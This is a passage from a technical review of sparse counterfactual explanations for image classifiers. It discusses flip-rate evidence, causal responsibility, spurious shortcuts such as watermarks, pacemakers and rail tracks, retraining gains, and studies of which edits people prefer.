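Two examples from Sobieski and colleagues show why. In a photograph of cucumbers, repainting one as a zucchini changes the label to "zucchini", although another cucumber is still in the picture. A second photograph shows a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labels it "volcano". An edit that makes the water a lighter blue and adds what look like stones changes the label to "seashore", although the volcano is untouched.

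This can happen because the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose "volcano" scores 5 and "seashore" scores 3. If adding water raises "seashore" to 6, the label changes while the score for "volcano" stays at 5. The edited region may have contributed nothing to the original decision. Sobieski and colleagues correctly interpret this example as showing what the classifier takes to be a seashore. They are less careful with a photograph of lemons among other objects, where turning the lemons orange changes the label from "lemon" to "orange". They say this can increase trust in the model. The edit shows that the classifier responds sensibly to orange-coloured fruit, but not that the lemons were the reason for the original label.

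### Random regions work almost as well

If a flip were good evidence that a region mattered to the original decision, editing regions chosen at random should cause flips much less often. The table compares Sobieski and colleagues' flip rates for the random masks mentioned earlier, regions chosen by attribution scores, and outlines of the whole animal.

| Region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
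|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores, 20% of the image | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Attribution scores, 30% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Outline of the animal, up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The first two rows used the same guidance strength, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a flip reveals about the region edited. If the region is equally likely to be attribution-based or random, a successful edit on zebras and sorrels raises the probability that it came from the attribution scores from 50% to 97.4/(97.4 + 87.6), or about 53%. For the other two pairs of classes, the probability rises to about 51%. Failed edits are more informative but rare. On zebras and sorrels, a failure would make a random region about 83% likely.

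These rates don't show that the classifier relies on the background. A random mask often covers part of the animal, and the generator may have used that part. The random regions were also smaller on average than the attribution-based ones, which may explain some of the difference. Sobieski and colleagues present the method's success with random regions as versatility. That is fair for an editing tool, but it is a drawback for an explanation, because a test that nearly every region passes can't identify the important ones.

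Confining the edit to an animal's outline has a different advantage. The outline contains little besides the animal, so if the classification flips, changing the animal was enough to flip it. Changing only the background might also have been enough. Repeating the search with the mask inverted would test this.

### When either of two features is enough

Sobieski and colleagues could change a cat's label to "tiger" by editing either its paws or its snout, and an arctic fox's label to "red fox" by editing either its ears and muzzle or its paws and stomach. Each edit alone suggests that the classifier relies on one part of the animal, but each pair of edits suggests that it can use at least two.

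Suppose a toy classifier's label depends only on whether the paws and the snout are striped. The cat has no stripes and the tiger has stripes on both. The table shows which edits change the label under three possible rules.

| Rule for "tiger" | Cat: stripe the paws | Cat: stripe the snout | Tiger: clear the paws | Tiger: clear the snout | Tiger: clear both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped paws | Flips | No change | Flips | No change | Flips |
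| Striped paws or a striped snout | Flips | Flips | No change | No change | Flips |
| Striped paws and a striped snout | No change | No change | Flips | Flips | Flips |

Under the second rule, one edit changes the cat's label to tiger, but changing the tiger's label to cat takes two, because either feature alone is enough for the tiger label. Someone who cleared only the tiger's paws would see no change in the label and might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores paws.

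The first column also shows how little a single successful edit reveals. If adding stripes to the cat's paws changes the label, the classifier can't be using the third rule, but it could be using either of the first two, and the snout matters in only one of them.

Many classifiers add up evidence instead of following strict rules, so the same edit can change the label of one image but not another. For example, the portrait classifier of Bender, Kunz and colleagues relied on both hair colour and sex, and edits to one feature changed its decision only about half the time. Suppose a portrait counts as blond when the scores for hair and face add up to more than zero. In one portrait the hair scores 1.0 and the face 0.6. Darkening the hair to −1.0 gives a total of −0.4, and the label changes. In another portrait the face scores 1.4, so the same edit leaves a total of 0.4 and the label stays, even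 though the classifier used the same rule.

A gallery of only successful edits is therefore misleading. It will contain mostly portraits in which the untouched feature happened to be weak, so hair will look more decisive than it is. The gallery should also include failed edits. Changing both features at once flips the label more reliably, but the edit is no longer sparse and doesn't separate the effects of the two features.

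### A few pixels that keep the label

One can also ask which part of an image is enough to keep the original label when everything else is hidden. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for a minimal set of pixels $S$ such that

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau,$$

where $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average colour, $f_c$ is the classifier's confidence in the original class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 99%. Their search starts with the whole image and repeatedly hides the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. The last pixels to survive are the ones it keeps.

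A ResNet18 network correctly labelled 95.17% of the full test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With only 5% of each image kept, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels, it correctly labelled 94.76%. Four people who tried to classify such reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average only 9.14% of the image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

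Carter and colleagues' result is convincing because they also tested random pixels. When they kept a random 5% of the pixels, the same ResNet18 was right only 10.08% of the time. The gap between chosen and random pixels is far wider than for Sobieski and colleagues' regions, probably because a generator can add evidence for a class almost anywhere, while hiding pixels can't add any.

A second search method found sets of pixels that differed from the surviving ones but were also sufficient. The sets were also specific to the network. Another ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of images correctly when shown just the pixels that had survived for the first network. Carter and colleagues conclude that networks can reach the same label through many different patterns.

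They also trained new networks on the remnants alone. These networks reached 94.96% accuracy on the remnants of test images, against 51.27% when both training and testing used random pixels. They take this as proof that the patterns are real regularities in the data. The evidence is weaker than that, because the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the positions of the surviving pixels could reveal the class even if their colours did not.

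A more basic limitation is that a set of pixels can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. Carter and colleagues showed that 51 pixels can be enough to produce the label, but the label might well stay the same if those 51 were hidden and the other 973 left visible. The masked images are also unlike the training data, so the earlier objection applies to them too.

Even so, if a network does rely on scattered, meaningless pixels, a counterfactual method that makes only realistic edits, such as changes to beaks or stripes, can't show this. Carter and colleagues warn that explanation methods designed to match people's expectations may lead users to think a model works as intended.

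### Sufficient sets and degrees of responsibility

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) sets out a standard, exact definition of a cause. Under the everyday "but for" test, which is a special case of this definition, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. A region passes this test in a weak sense if editing it flips the label, because the label would have changed if the region had looked different. The random-region results suggest that almost any large enough region passes when the replacement content can be anything.

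*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) avoids this by giving each pixel only two states, visible or hidden, so a region matters only through what it contains. In the definition it uses, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classification when all others are hidden. In the toy example, if hiding a part counts as removing its stripes, the tiger has two such sets under the "or" rule, the paws alone and the snout alone, and only one under the "and" rule, which contains both.

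Sufficient sets don't show how much the label depends on each part. For that, *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) assigns each pixel a degree of responsibility. A pixel is a cause if there is some set of other pixels that one can hide without changing the label, after which hiding this pixel does change it. If the smallest such set has $k$ members, the pixel's responsibility is

$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

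Treating the tiger's paws and snout as one pixel each gives a different result for every rule.

| Rule for "tiger" | Responsibility of the paws | Responsibility of the snout |
|---|---|---|
| Striped paws | 1 | 0 |
| Striped paws or a striped snout | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Striped paws and a striped snout | 1 | 1 |

Under the "or" rule, the paws make a difference only after the snout is hidden, so $k=1$. The measure can therefore detect redundant features that testing one region at a time would miss. But calculating it exactly requires checking every set of other pixels. Even if the image is divided into just 30 regions, each region has about 537 million sets of other regions to check.

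Whether a pixel counts as a cause can also depend on the rest of the image. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) construct a classifier of black-and-white images whose label depends on the first pixel only when all the other pixels are white. With four other pixels, that is one of 16 possible backgrounds. A counterfactual for the all-white background would correctly show that changing the first pixel flips the label, but the same change would have no effect on the label with the other 15. Chockler and Halpern admit that the example is contrived, but the same thing happened with the two portraits.

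The general theory requires an explanation to hold across many backgrounds. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a single background because requiring many gives much less intuitive results for images. This makes explanations easier to read but ties them to one image and one way of hiding pixels. The simplified definition of responsibility also assumes that areas of an image are independent of one another. That assumption is harmless when studying the classifier, which accepts any combination of pixels, but not when studying real animals, whose paws and snouts tend to match. Chockler and Halpern note that no current approach handles such connections.

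### Checks that make a flip more informative

A small edit may change the classifier's decision through an adversarial pattern inside the permitted region, in which case the visible change doesn't explain the decision. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues test for this by training a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random start and checking whether the edit also changes the second network's decision. For "blond" portraits, 92% of DiME's edits changed the classifier's decision, but only 64.1% of those also changed the imitator's. For their own method, SCE, the figures were 91% and 97.8%. Bender, Kunz and colleagues warn that an adversarial pattern would pass this test if it changes the decision of every network trained on the same data. The test may also reject real explanations, since Carter and colleagues' results suggest that two networks can rely on different features.

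If two counterfactuals of the same image change the classifier's decision through different features, neither feature was the only one able to change it. SCE looks for such alternatives by locking what an earlier counterfactual changed, so that the next search has to change something else. In one illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first counterfactual removes the bow tie, and the second, with the bow tie locked, removes the hat. For "blond" portraits, SCE could change the label either through hair colour or through features associated with being male or female.

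Repeating the search with new random noise produces much less diverse edits than using the lock. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues score diversity by comparing the directions of two edits, from 0 for the same direction to 100 for right angles. On the synthetic Square images, SCE scored 95.5 with the lock and 7.4 with new random noise instead.

The lock can hide redundant features. If either of two features is enough for the classifier to label an image "tiger", the first successful edit has to change both. The lock then stops the second search from changing either one, so that search finds nothing, and the user sees a single edit with no sign that either feature alone would have been enough for the label. Finding only one counterfactual is also weak evidence that no others exist, because the search may have failed.

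The reverse edit helps detect redundancy. It has to start from a different photograph, since on the same one it could simply restore the original pixels. After changing the classifier's answer from "cat" to "tiger" by editing a cat's paws, one would take a photograph of a real tiger and try to get "cat" by editing only its paws. In the toy example, if both edits succeed, only the rule based on the paws alone fits. If the edit works on the cat but not on the tiger, that points to the "or" rule. The conclusion is less certain for real photographs, because a tiger differs from a cat in many more than two features. Sobieski and colleagues edited in both directions for every pair of classes, but their flip rates combine the two, so they don't show whether one direction was harder.

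To check whether the chosen region is special, one would run the same search, with the same guidance, on 19 random control regions in each photograph. These would have the same size and shape as the chosen region and not overlap it. If only one of the 20 regions flips the prediction, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it would be the chosen one by luck. But at the lowest flip rate that Sobieski and colleagues report for random regions, about 17 of the 19 controls would also flip the prediction. With a search that strong, it would be more useful to compare the weakest guidance that produces a flip in each region, because a region the classifier is sensitive to should need less.

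## Do sparse counterfactuals expose spurious features?

One edit rarely reveals a fault in a classifier, because a viewer can't tell whether it shows a feature the classifier relies on generally or something particular to that photograph. A developer can instead edit many unrelated photographs towards the same class and look for a feature that appears repeatedly. Boreiko and colleagues found the watermark fault this way.

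### Watermarks and shark cages

When researchers edited photographs towards the class "granny smith", a green apple, marks that looked like text kept appearing. In one example, they edited a photograph of bell peppers until their robust classifier was 94% confident that it showed Granny Smiths. Text has nothing to do with apples, and almost none of the class's training photographs showed any, so they suspected watermarks and checked the photographs by hand. Of the 1,300 photographs, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those had the watermark of iStockphoto, a picture agency. Other classes also contain watermarked photographs, but apparently none has so many with the same watermark.

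The edits and the count made the fault plausible but did not show that a real watermark affects the decision. Boreiko and colleagues therefore drew the iStockphoto watermark onto the test photographs and ran three classifiers on them. In the table, precision is the share of "granny smith" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of Granny Smith photographs that the classifier recognises. EfficientNet-B7 is a more accurate network that was also trained on a much larger private collection of photographs.

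| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, "granny smith" | Recall, "granny smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The edits came from the robust classifier, but precision also fell for the other two classifiers. With the watermark added, nearly half of the ordinary ResNet50's "granny smith" predictions were wrong.

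The percentages make the fault look more common than it is. They are consistent with a test set containing 30 photographs of Granny Smiths. If so, the ordinary ResNet50 wrongly labelled 3 other photographs as Granny Smiths before the watermark was added and 22 after. If the other 999 classes had as many test photographs, that is 19 more mistakes in about 30,000 photographs. The watermark alone seldom makes the model label something else a Granny Smith, and most of the loss in overall accuracy must have come from other confusions. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the lines in the watermark resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels.

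That resemblance also complicates the test, because drawing anything across a photograph may produce false predictions of some class. They argue that nothing in the watermark looks like an apple, so the association must come from the training photographs. This is convincing alongside the count of 53, but adding a different watermark of the same size would have been a useful control.

They found a second fault in edits towards "white shark", which often contained grids, unlike edits towards "tiger shark" and "hammerhead". When they edited a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when they edited it towards "white shark", only a grid appeared. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the diver with the camera. The evidence is weaker here because the main text gives neither a count of these photographs nor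 a test of adding a cage to other pictures. An appendix adds a third case, in which edits towards "tench", a freshwater fish, contained human features.

Edits have an advantage over saliency maps here. A saliency map could reveal the cages only in photographs of sharks where cages were already visible. Boreiko and colleagues could start from a photograph of a reef, because their search added whatever raised the classifier's confidence.

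It is less clear that the edits had to be sparse. For these discoveries, the main text shows only $l_{1.5}$ edits and no denser ones to compare them with. An $l_2$ search follows the gradient of the same classifier and differs mainly in how it spreads the change across pixels, so it might well have produced text and grids too. Sparsity could have made them easier to notice against an unchanged background, but the examples don't test this.

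### Editing the shortcut instead of the class

An edit can also test a suspected shortcut. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) did this with their method FastDiME in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. For example, a classifier might diagnose an enlarged heart from the presence of a pacemaker. To test this, they trained a second classifier to recognise pacemakers and used it to guide an edit that removed the pacemaker from the X-ray. They then ran the first classifier on the edited X-ray to see whether its diagnosis changed.

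To know the right answer in advance, they trained classifiers on data with different amounts of bias. In the most biased set, 100% of the positive cases had the shortcut. In the others it was 75% and 50%, and the 50% set was fully balanced. They then edited a balanced test set, removing the shortcut where it was present and adding it where it was absent, and measured the average change in confidence,

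$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(x_i)-f(x_i^{c})\big|,$$

where $f$ is the confidence in the positive class, $x_i$ is an original image and $x_i^{c}$ is the same image with the shortcut removed or added. The last two columns give the change with its sign, so a negative number means that confidence fell.

| Task and shortcut | Positive cases with the shortcut | Average size of change | Shortcut removed | Shortcut added |
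|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
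| Age from a portrait, smile | 100% | 0.32 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.17 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The average change in confidence grew with the bias in all four tasks, so the test is useful for comparing classifiers, but its result is harder to interpret for a single classifier. Editing pacemakers changed the balanced classifier's confidence by 0.12 on average, almost as much as the 0.15 for the classifier trained at 75%. The edits probably also change the picture in other ways that any classifier may react to. The signed changes separate the two classifiers much better because random disturbances cancel out. Removing the pacemaker lowered the biased classifier's confidence by 0.14 and hardly affected the balanced one's.

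The result also depends on whether the edit adds or removes the feature. Removing chest drains lowered the most biased lung classifier's confidence by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. An auditor who only removed drains would have seen little sign of how heavily the classifier relied on them.

A simpler check is to compare performance on biased and balanced test sets. The most biased heart classifier scored a random positive case above a random negative one 98% of the time on data with the same bias, but 58% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%. Weng and colleagues explain that such a drop can't show whether the classifier uses pacemakers or text markers if the two tend to appear in the same X-rays. An edit that changes the pacemaker and leaves the text alone can show this.

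Whether that condition holds depends on the image generator, which may have learned the same correlations as the classifier. A generator that removes the pacemaker might also shrink the heart, and the change in diagnosis would then be correct. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the medical shortcut classifiers only on images of diseased patients and confined the edits with a mask. On the chest X-rays, the mask reduced the average distance between the edited and original images from 0.108 to 0.090 and barely changed the effect on the pacemaker classifier. All their detection results come from masked edits, so we don't know how much worse the test would be without a mask.

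In these experiments, a local edit confirms a suspicion someone already has. Someone must first think of pacemakers and label enough examples to train the classifier that guides the edits. In the watermark study, the edits themselves suggested the idea, which was then tested with a drawn watermark.

### Finding planted shortcuts and repairing the classifier

To test whether edits can reveal a shortcut without such a hint, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets. In the portraits, a tag resembling a copyright notice in the bottom right corner correlated with smiling. Square, the synthetic dataset described earlier, linked the brightness of a small square to that of its background. In the third dataset, all malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another, so a classifier could use the staining instead of the cells.

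Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), works as follows.

1. Train the smoothed copy of the classifier, mentioned earlier, to imitate it on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two images.
2. Add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and compute the smoothed copy's gradient through the whole denoising process. This suppresses the parts of the gradient that would make the image unrealistic. Move the image a step towards the target class.
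3. Undo any change to features that an earlier counterfactual of the same image has already used.
4. Use RePaint to restore original pixels where the edit doesn't need them changed.
5. Run the original classifier. Stop if its decision has changed, and otherwise return to step 2.

SCE restores pixels at every step, while ACE does so only at the end, so SCE's search continues until it finds an edit that is both sparse and successful. SCE then groups similar edits from the whole dataset and ranks the groups by their average effect on the representation, from largest to smallest.

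Success is measured by the gain, which is the share of test errors that disappears after retraining. The retraining method is called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A teacher decides whether each successful edit has changed the true label. For example, an image from Square might show a bright square on a bright background, which the classifier labels "bright". If an edit darkens only the background and the classifier switches to "dark", the classifier is wrong, because the square is as bright as before. The method then adds the edited image to the training set with the label "bright". If the edit darkens the square, "dark" is correct and the method discards the image. The classifier is trained further on the enlarged set and then tested on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

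Edits for this procedure should be sparse in concepts because the classifier can learn only from those that change the shortcut and leave the real feature alone. An edit that darkens both the square and the background changes the true label, so the teacher discards it, even though the background may have caused the prediction to flip.

The teacher in these experiments was a program with access to the right answers. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe the setup as a simulated user study that anyone can repeat. It measures whether the edits contain useful information, but not whether a person would notice it.

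### Does sparsity raise the gain?

The table shows the gain in percent reported in the 2025 paper and in the later rerun by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, who added their own method, DiDAE. A negative gain means retraining made the classifier worse.

| Task | Year | DiME | ACE | FastDiME | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles with a copyright tag, ResNet18 | 2025 | 3.0 | 37.8 | 8.3 | 69.6 | |
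| Smiles with a copyright tag, vision transformer | 2025 | −0.4 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 30.9 | |
| Square | 2025 | 9.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 | 93.4 | |
| Square | 2026 | 69.1 | 38.8 | 66.3 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| Tissue from two hospitals | 2025 | −3.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 | 22.0 | |
| Tissue from two hospitals | 2026 | −3.9 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 35.0 |

In the 2025 results, the sparser methods generally had larger gains. On both versions of the smile task and on the tissue samples, the four methods rank in the same order by concept sparsity as by gain. For the ResNet18 with the copyright tag, the sparsity scores and gains were 72.5 and 69.6 for SCE, 29.3 and 37.8 for ACE, 7.9 and 8.3 for FastDiME, and 4.3 and 3.0 for DiME. But the methods differ in much more than sparsity. On that task, they also rank in the same order by how often their flips also worked on a second network.

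Bender, Herrmann and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they removed one part of SCE at a time in an experiment on Square.

| Version of SCE | Gain | Errors left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.4% | 6.6 |
| New random noise in place of the lock on earlier changes | 89.9% | 10.1 |
| No pixel penalty and no RePaint | 68.7% | 31.3 |
| No diffusion model | 32.8% | 67.2 |
| No smoothing | 0.0% | 100 |

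Without the two mechanisms that make edits sparse, nearly five times as many errors remained after retraining as with the complete method. Failed edits can't explain the difference, because every edit still changed the classifier's prediction. But the edits changed the background, the feature the classifier mainly used, only about a quarter as often as they should have, while the complete method's edits changed it about as often as they should. This fits the reasoning about the teacher, since edits that mix the two features are of little use for retraining.

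SCE also uses RePaint to lock earlier changes, so removing RePaint damaged two parts of the method at once. Edit diversity fell from 95.5 to 6.5. This drop probably isn't the main cause of the lost gain, because removing the lock alone reduced diversity almost as much but lowered the gain by only 3.5 points.

The experiment therefore supports sparsity, but less strongly than it supports the diffusion model or the smoothing. It also covers only one synthetic dataset, in which the real feature and the shortcut occupy separate areas of the image. Restoring pixels works best under that condition.

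ACE shows that sparsity isn't enough. In 2025, its sparsity score on Square was nearly perfect, but the score covered only the few images it managed to flip. These were too few to retrain the classifier, and ACE's gain was zero.

### Why did the results change in 2026?

In the rerun, DiME's gain on Square was 69.1% instead of 9.3%, and FastDiME's was 66.3% instead of −3.3%. Neither paper explains the difference, but the published details rule out some possible causes.

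The definition of gain changed slightly. Bender, Kunz and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut and average the results. Since their test set contains equal numbers of each combination, this average equals ordinary accuracy, so the change in definition can't explain the jump.

They also averaged four runs on Square. ACE gained 38.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.8 points, as would happen if two runs gained nothing and two gained about 78%. A single run of ACE can therefore be badly misleading, and its zero gain in 2025 may have been bad luck. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the results for DiME and FastDiME, because their gains varied between runs by only 3.5 and 7.4 points.

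The results on tissue hardly changed, which suggests that the cause is specific to Square, such as how the researchers generated the images, trained the classifier or chose the edits for retraining. In 2026 they gave every method the same budget of 800 edits for training and 200 for validation. They also say that a few reasonable examples may be enough for a large gain on a simple dataset. DiME's result fits this, since only 8% of the images had an edit that also flipped a second network's prediction.

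The low figures from 2025 are poor evidence that less sparse methods can't expose a shortcut. In the 2026 results, gain also no longer rises consistently with sparsity. FastDiME was the sparsest method on Square, yet SCE had a much higher gain. DiME was the sparsest on tissue and made the classifier slightly worse, while SCE was the least sparse and had a gain of 22.2%. The sparsest method had the highest gain only on the portraits sorted by hair colour, where DiDAE had a gain of 35.5%, against 23.4% for SCE, 16.0% for DiME and 13.1% for FastDiME. The two papers measure sparsity differently, which may explain part of the change.

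Bender, Kunz and colleagues give more weight to gain than to their other scores. An adversarial pattern that transfers between networks can do well on the other scores, but adding it to the training set doesn't teach the classifier to ignore the shortcut. They also call gain coarse and dependent on the teacher. To reduce the work for a human teacher, they grouped DiDAE's edits by the concept each one changed and labelled each group once. On Square, this worked as well as having a program judge each edit (80.1% against 79.2%). On the portraits, gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the groups were less clean and one label could admit or discard a whole group.

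Retraining with counterfactuals also did better than several methods that need labels for the shortcut. On Square, GroupDRO, which trains the classifier to do well on the group where it does worst, gained 20.8%. Two methods that use labelled examples to locate the shortcut inside the network and suppress it both reached 56.2%, while DiDAE reached 80.1%. The advantage was smaller when the task was to tell crocodiles from lizards and the shortcut was the animal's surroundings. DiDAE gained 16.3% on that task, and the best other method gained 10.7%.

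Bender, Kunz and colleagues tried deleting the shortcut from the network's representation, with a simple linear classifier on top of a pretrained network, but this helped less than retraining. Deletion gave a gain of 53.4% on Square and 22.6% on the portraits, compared with 84.7% and 70.6% for retraining. They think the network stores the same concept in several places, so deleting it in one place leaves copies behind.

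### Rail tracks

Bender, Kunz and colleagues also looked for a shortcut that nobody had planted. They used DiDAE to rank the concepts in its dictionary by their influence on the classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The top concept changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came second, with 40 flips that passed DiDAE's check, and graffiti came third. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but not rail tracks.

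The concept's automatic name, "tracks", was misleading without the images. They showed a view straight down a receding track, often with no car in it, and the classifier labelled such an empty track "freight car". The first author looked at the pairs of images and marked the concept as spurious.

After one round of retraining, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and presence of tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a 21.6% reduction in error. The practical benefit is hard to judge from so few photographs. Before retraining, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would have raised the average by 0.9 percentage points, more than the whole improvement. The evidence that the classifier classifies an empty track as a freight car is stronger than the evidence that retraining improved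 its performance on real photographs.

They tested the repair more thoroughly with a shortcut they had planted by keeping only training photographs in which fireboats had a water jet and lifeboats didn't. DiDAE ranked the water jet first among the directions in its dictionary. After retraining, accuracy rose most on photographs without a jet, where the shortcut had done the most harm, from 93.4% to 98.1%. On photographs with a jet, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%. This was an easy test of discovery, however, because they had selected the training photographs using the dictionary's own water-jet concept, so the dictionary was certain to contain the shortcut.

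The shortcut became visible because each group of edits changed one entry in the dictionary and a person could compare many pairs of images. DiDAE has no mask, so few-pixel edits played no part in finding the tracks.

### How a mask can hide a fault

A mask limits in advance which changes a viewer can see, so it can hide evidence of a shortcut along with the clutter. In an example from Sobieski and colleagues, an unrestricted edit of a jay photograph towards "bulbul" altered the copyright caption, which they count among the changes that make the explanation hard to read. They would be right about most photographs, since a diffusion model tends to disturb details everywhere. But text-like marks were the first sign of the watermark fault, and a developer who had dismissed them as clutter would have missed it.

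Nothing suggests that this classifier relies on the caption, but an edit restricted to the bird's head can't show whether it does. Changing the caption might also have been enough to change the prediction. Sobieski and colleagues' method could test this directly if the user drew the region around the caption, left the bird unchanged, and repeated the edit on an equally large patch of branch as a control.

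Masks that follow the object's outline prevent counterfactuals from exposing spurious features outside it, such as the cages around white sharks, the snow behind wolves and the tracks under freight cars. Zhang, Yin and Lee impose this limit by restricting swaps to the animal, and choosing a zebra's outline as the region has the same effect. Boreiko and colleagues' own measure of quality has the same bias. They count it as a success when changes stay close to the object, so text next to the bell peppers would count against the edit that helped to expose the watermark.

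Regions chosen from attribution scores are better, because they can include the background if the classifier responds to it. But in Sobieski and colleagues' example, the scores show which pixels support the current label. They may highlight a watermark already in a photograph of apples. In a photograph of bell peppers without a watermark, the empty corner where one could appear isn't particularly important for "bell pepper", so the region may well leave it out. The edit then can't add the watermark, which the classifier associates with apples.

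Applying the mask after the search can also undo the flip, as with ACE. Weng and colleagues tested this on portraits by letting FastDiME edit without a mask and then using RePaint to restore the areas that had changed little. The flip rate fell from 99.8% to 64.0% for smiles and from 99.7% to 54.0% for age. Part of the drop may have occurred because RePaint also redraws the area inside the mask without guidance from the classifier. With the mask built into the search, the flip rate was about 99%.

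Shortcuts that affect the whole image are even harder to expose. Suppose a tissue classifier relies on the colour of the stain and a method may edit only 10% of the image. The other 90% keeps the original hospital's stain colour. The search then has to flip the decision in some other way, perhaps by altering a few cells, and a pathologist could conclude that the classifier relies on cells. Overall brightness, blur and a camera's colour balance would present the same problem. A penalty on changed pixels also favours editing cells, because changing the stain alters far more pixels than changing a cell.

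The experiments don't show that every mask fails in this way. In the 2025 tests on tissue samples, SCE and FastDiME, which both use masks, changed the classifier's main feature about 65% as often as they should have, compared with only 2% for DiME, which has no mask. FastDiME's mask includes every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, so it can cover the whole image if the stain changes everywhere, whereas a mask limited to a fixed percentage of the image can't. SCE has a different weakness with global cues, because it also relies on separate areas to make its second counterfactual differ from the first. In the 2026 rerun on tissue, its two edits of the same image had a diversity score of zero, so the second added nothing new.

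A developer who suspects a global cue can run the search twice, once limited to a small region and once over the whole image. If the small edits keep failing to change the prediction at a strength that works on the whole image, the evidence may be spread across the image. The developer can then check the unrestricted edits for a change in colour or brightness that recurs across many images.

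## Do people understand a classifier better from sparse counterfactuals?

Nobody seems to have shown yet that people understand an image classifier better when its counterfactuals are sparser. Some researchers have compared edits of different sparsity by asking people which ones they like. Others have tested what people can do after seeing counterfactuals, but they compared counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation, or with no explanation, and didn't vary how sparse the edits were. The retraining experiments in the last section aren't evidence of better human understanding either, because most of them used a program in place of the human teacher.

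### Which edits people prefer

Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 volunteer machine-learning researchers three edits for each of 94 images, made with the $l_1$, $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$ budgets described earlier. None of the volunteers worked on visual counterfactuals or had seen the images before. They could mark any edit as realistic, as introducing meaningful features of the target class, or as making changes that were "subtle, yet understandable". The last column gives the probability of a gap between the two best distances at least as large as the one observed, if there were no real difference between them.

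| Judged to be | $l_1$ | $l_{1.5}$ | $l_2$ | p-value, best against second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% | 0.02 |
| Meaningful | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 0.6 |
| Subtle, yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% | 0.00005 |

The sparsest edits came last on every question. They came last even on subtlety, perhaps because people could make little sense of a few garish pixels. The $l_{1.5}$ edits beat the $l_2$ edits on realism and subtlety, and the two nearly tied on meaningful features.

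With the test that Boreiko and colleagues used, a gap of 7.6 percentage points among 18 people can give a p-value as low as 0.00005 only if every judgement counts as a separate observation. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values may overstate the evidence that other researchers would agree.

Nobody asked the participants to predict or explain the classifier's decisions, so the ratings say nothing about their understanding of it.

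### Retinal images and clinicians

The preference for sparser edits may not carry over to other kinds of image. In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues edited photographs of the retina to add or remove signs of an eye disease caused by diabetes. They compared $l_{1.5}$, $l_2$ and $l_4$ distances on the same classifier, which averages an ordinary network and a robust one. The $l_4$ distance spreads change more evenly than $l_2$. In the earlier example of three pixels with gradients of 4, 2 and 1, it would divide the change 41%, 33% and 26%.

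They found that the $l_{1.5}$ edits looked "cartoon-like" and the $l_4$ edits much more natural, the reverse of the preference for sparser edits on ImageNet. This was their own impression, without participants. The choice of distance hardly affected how well the changed areas overlapped with outlined lesions, with a score of 0.13 for $l_{1.5}$ and 0.12 for the other two distances.

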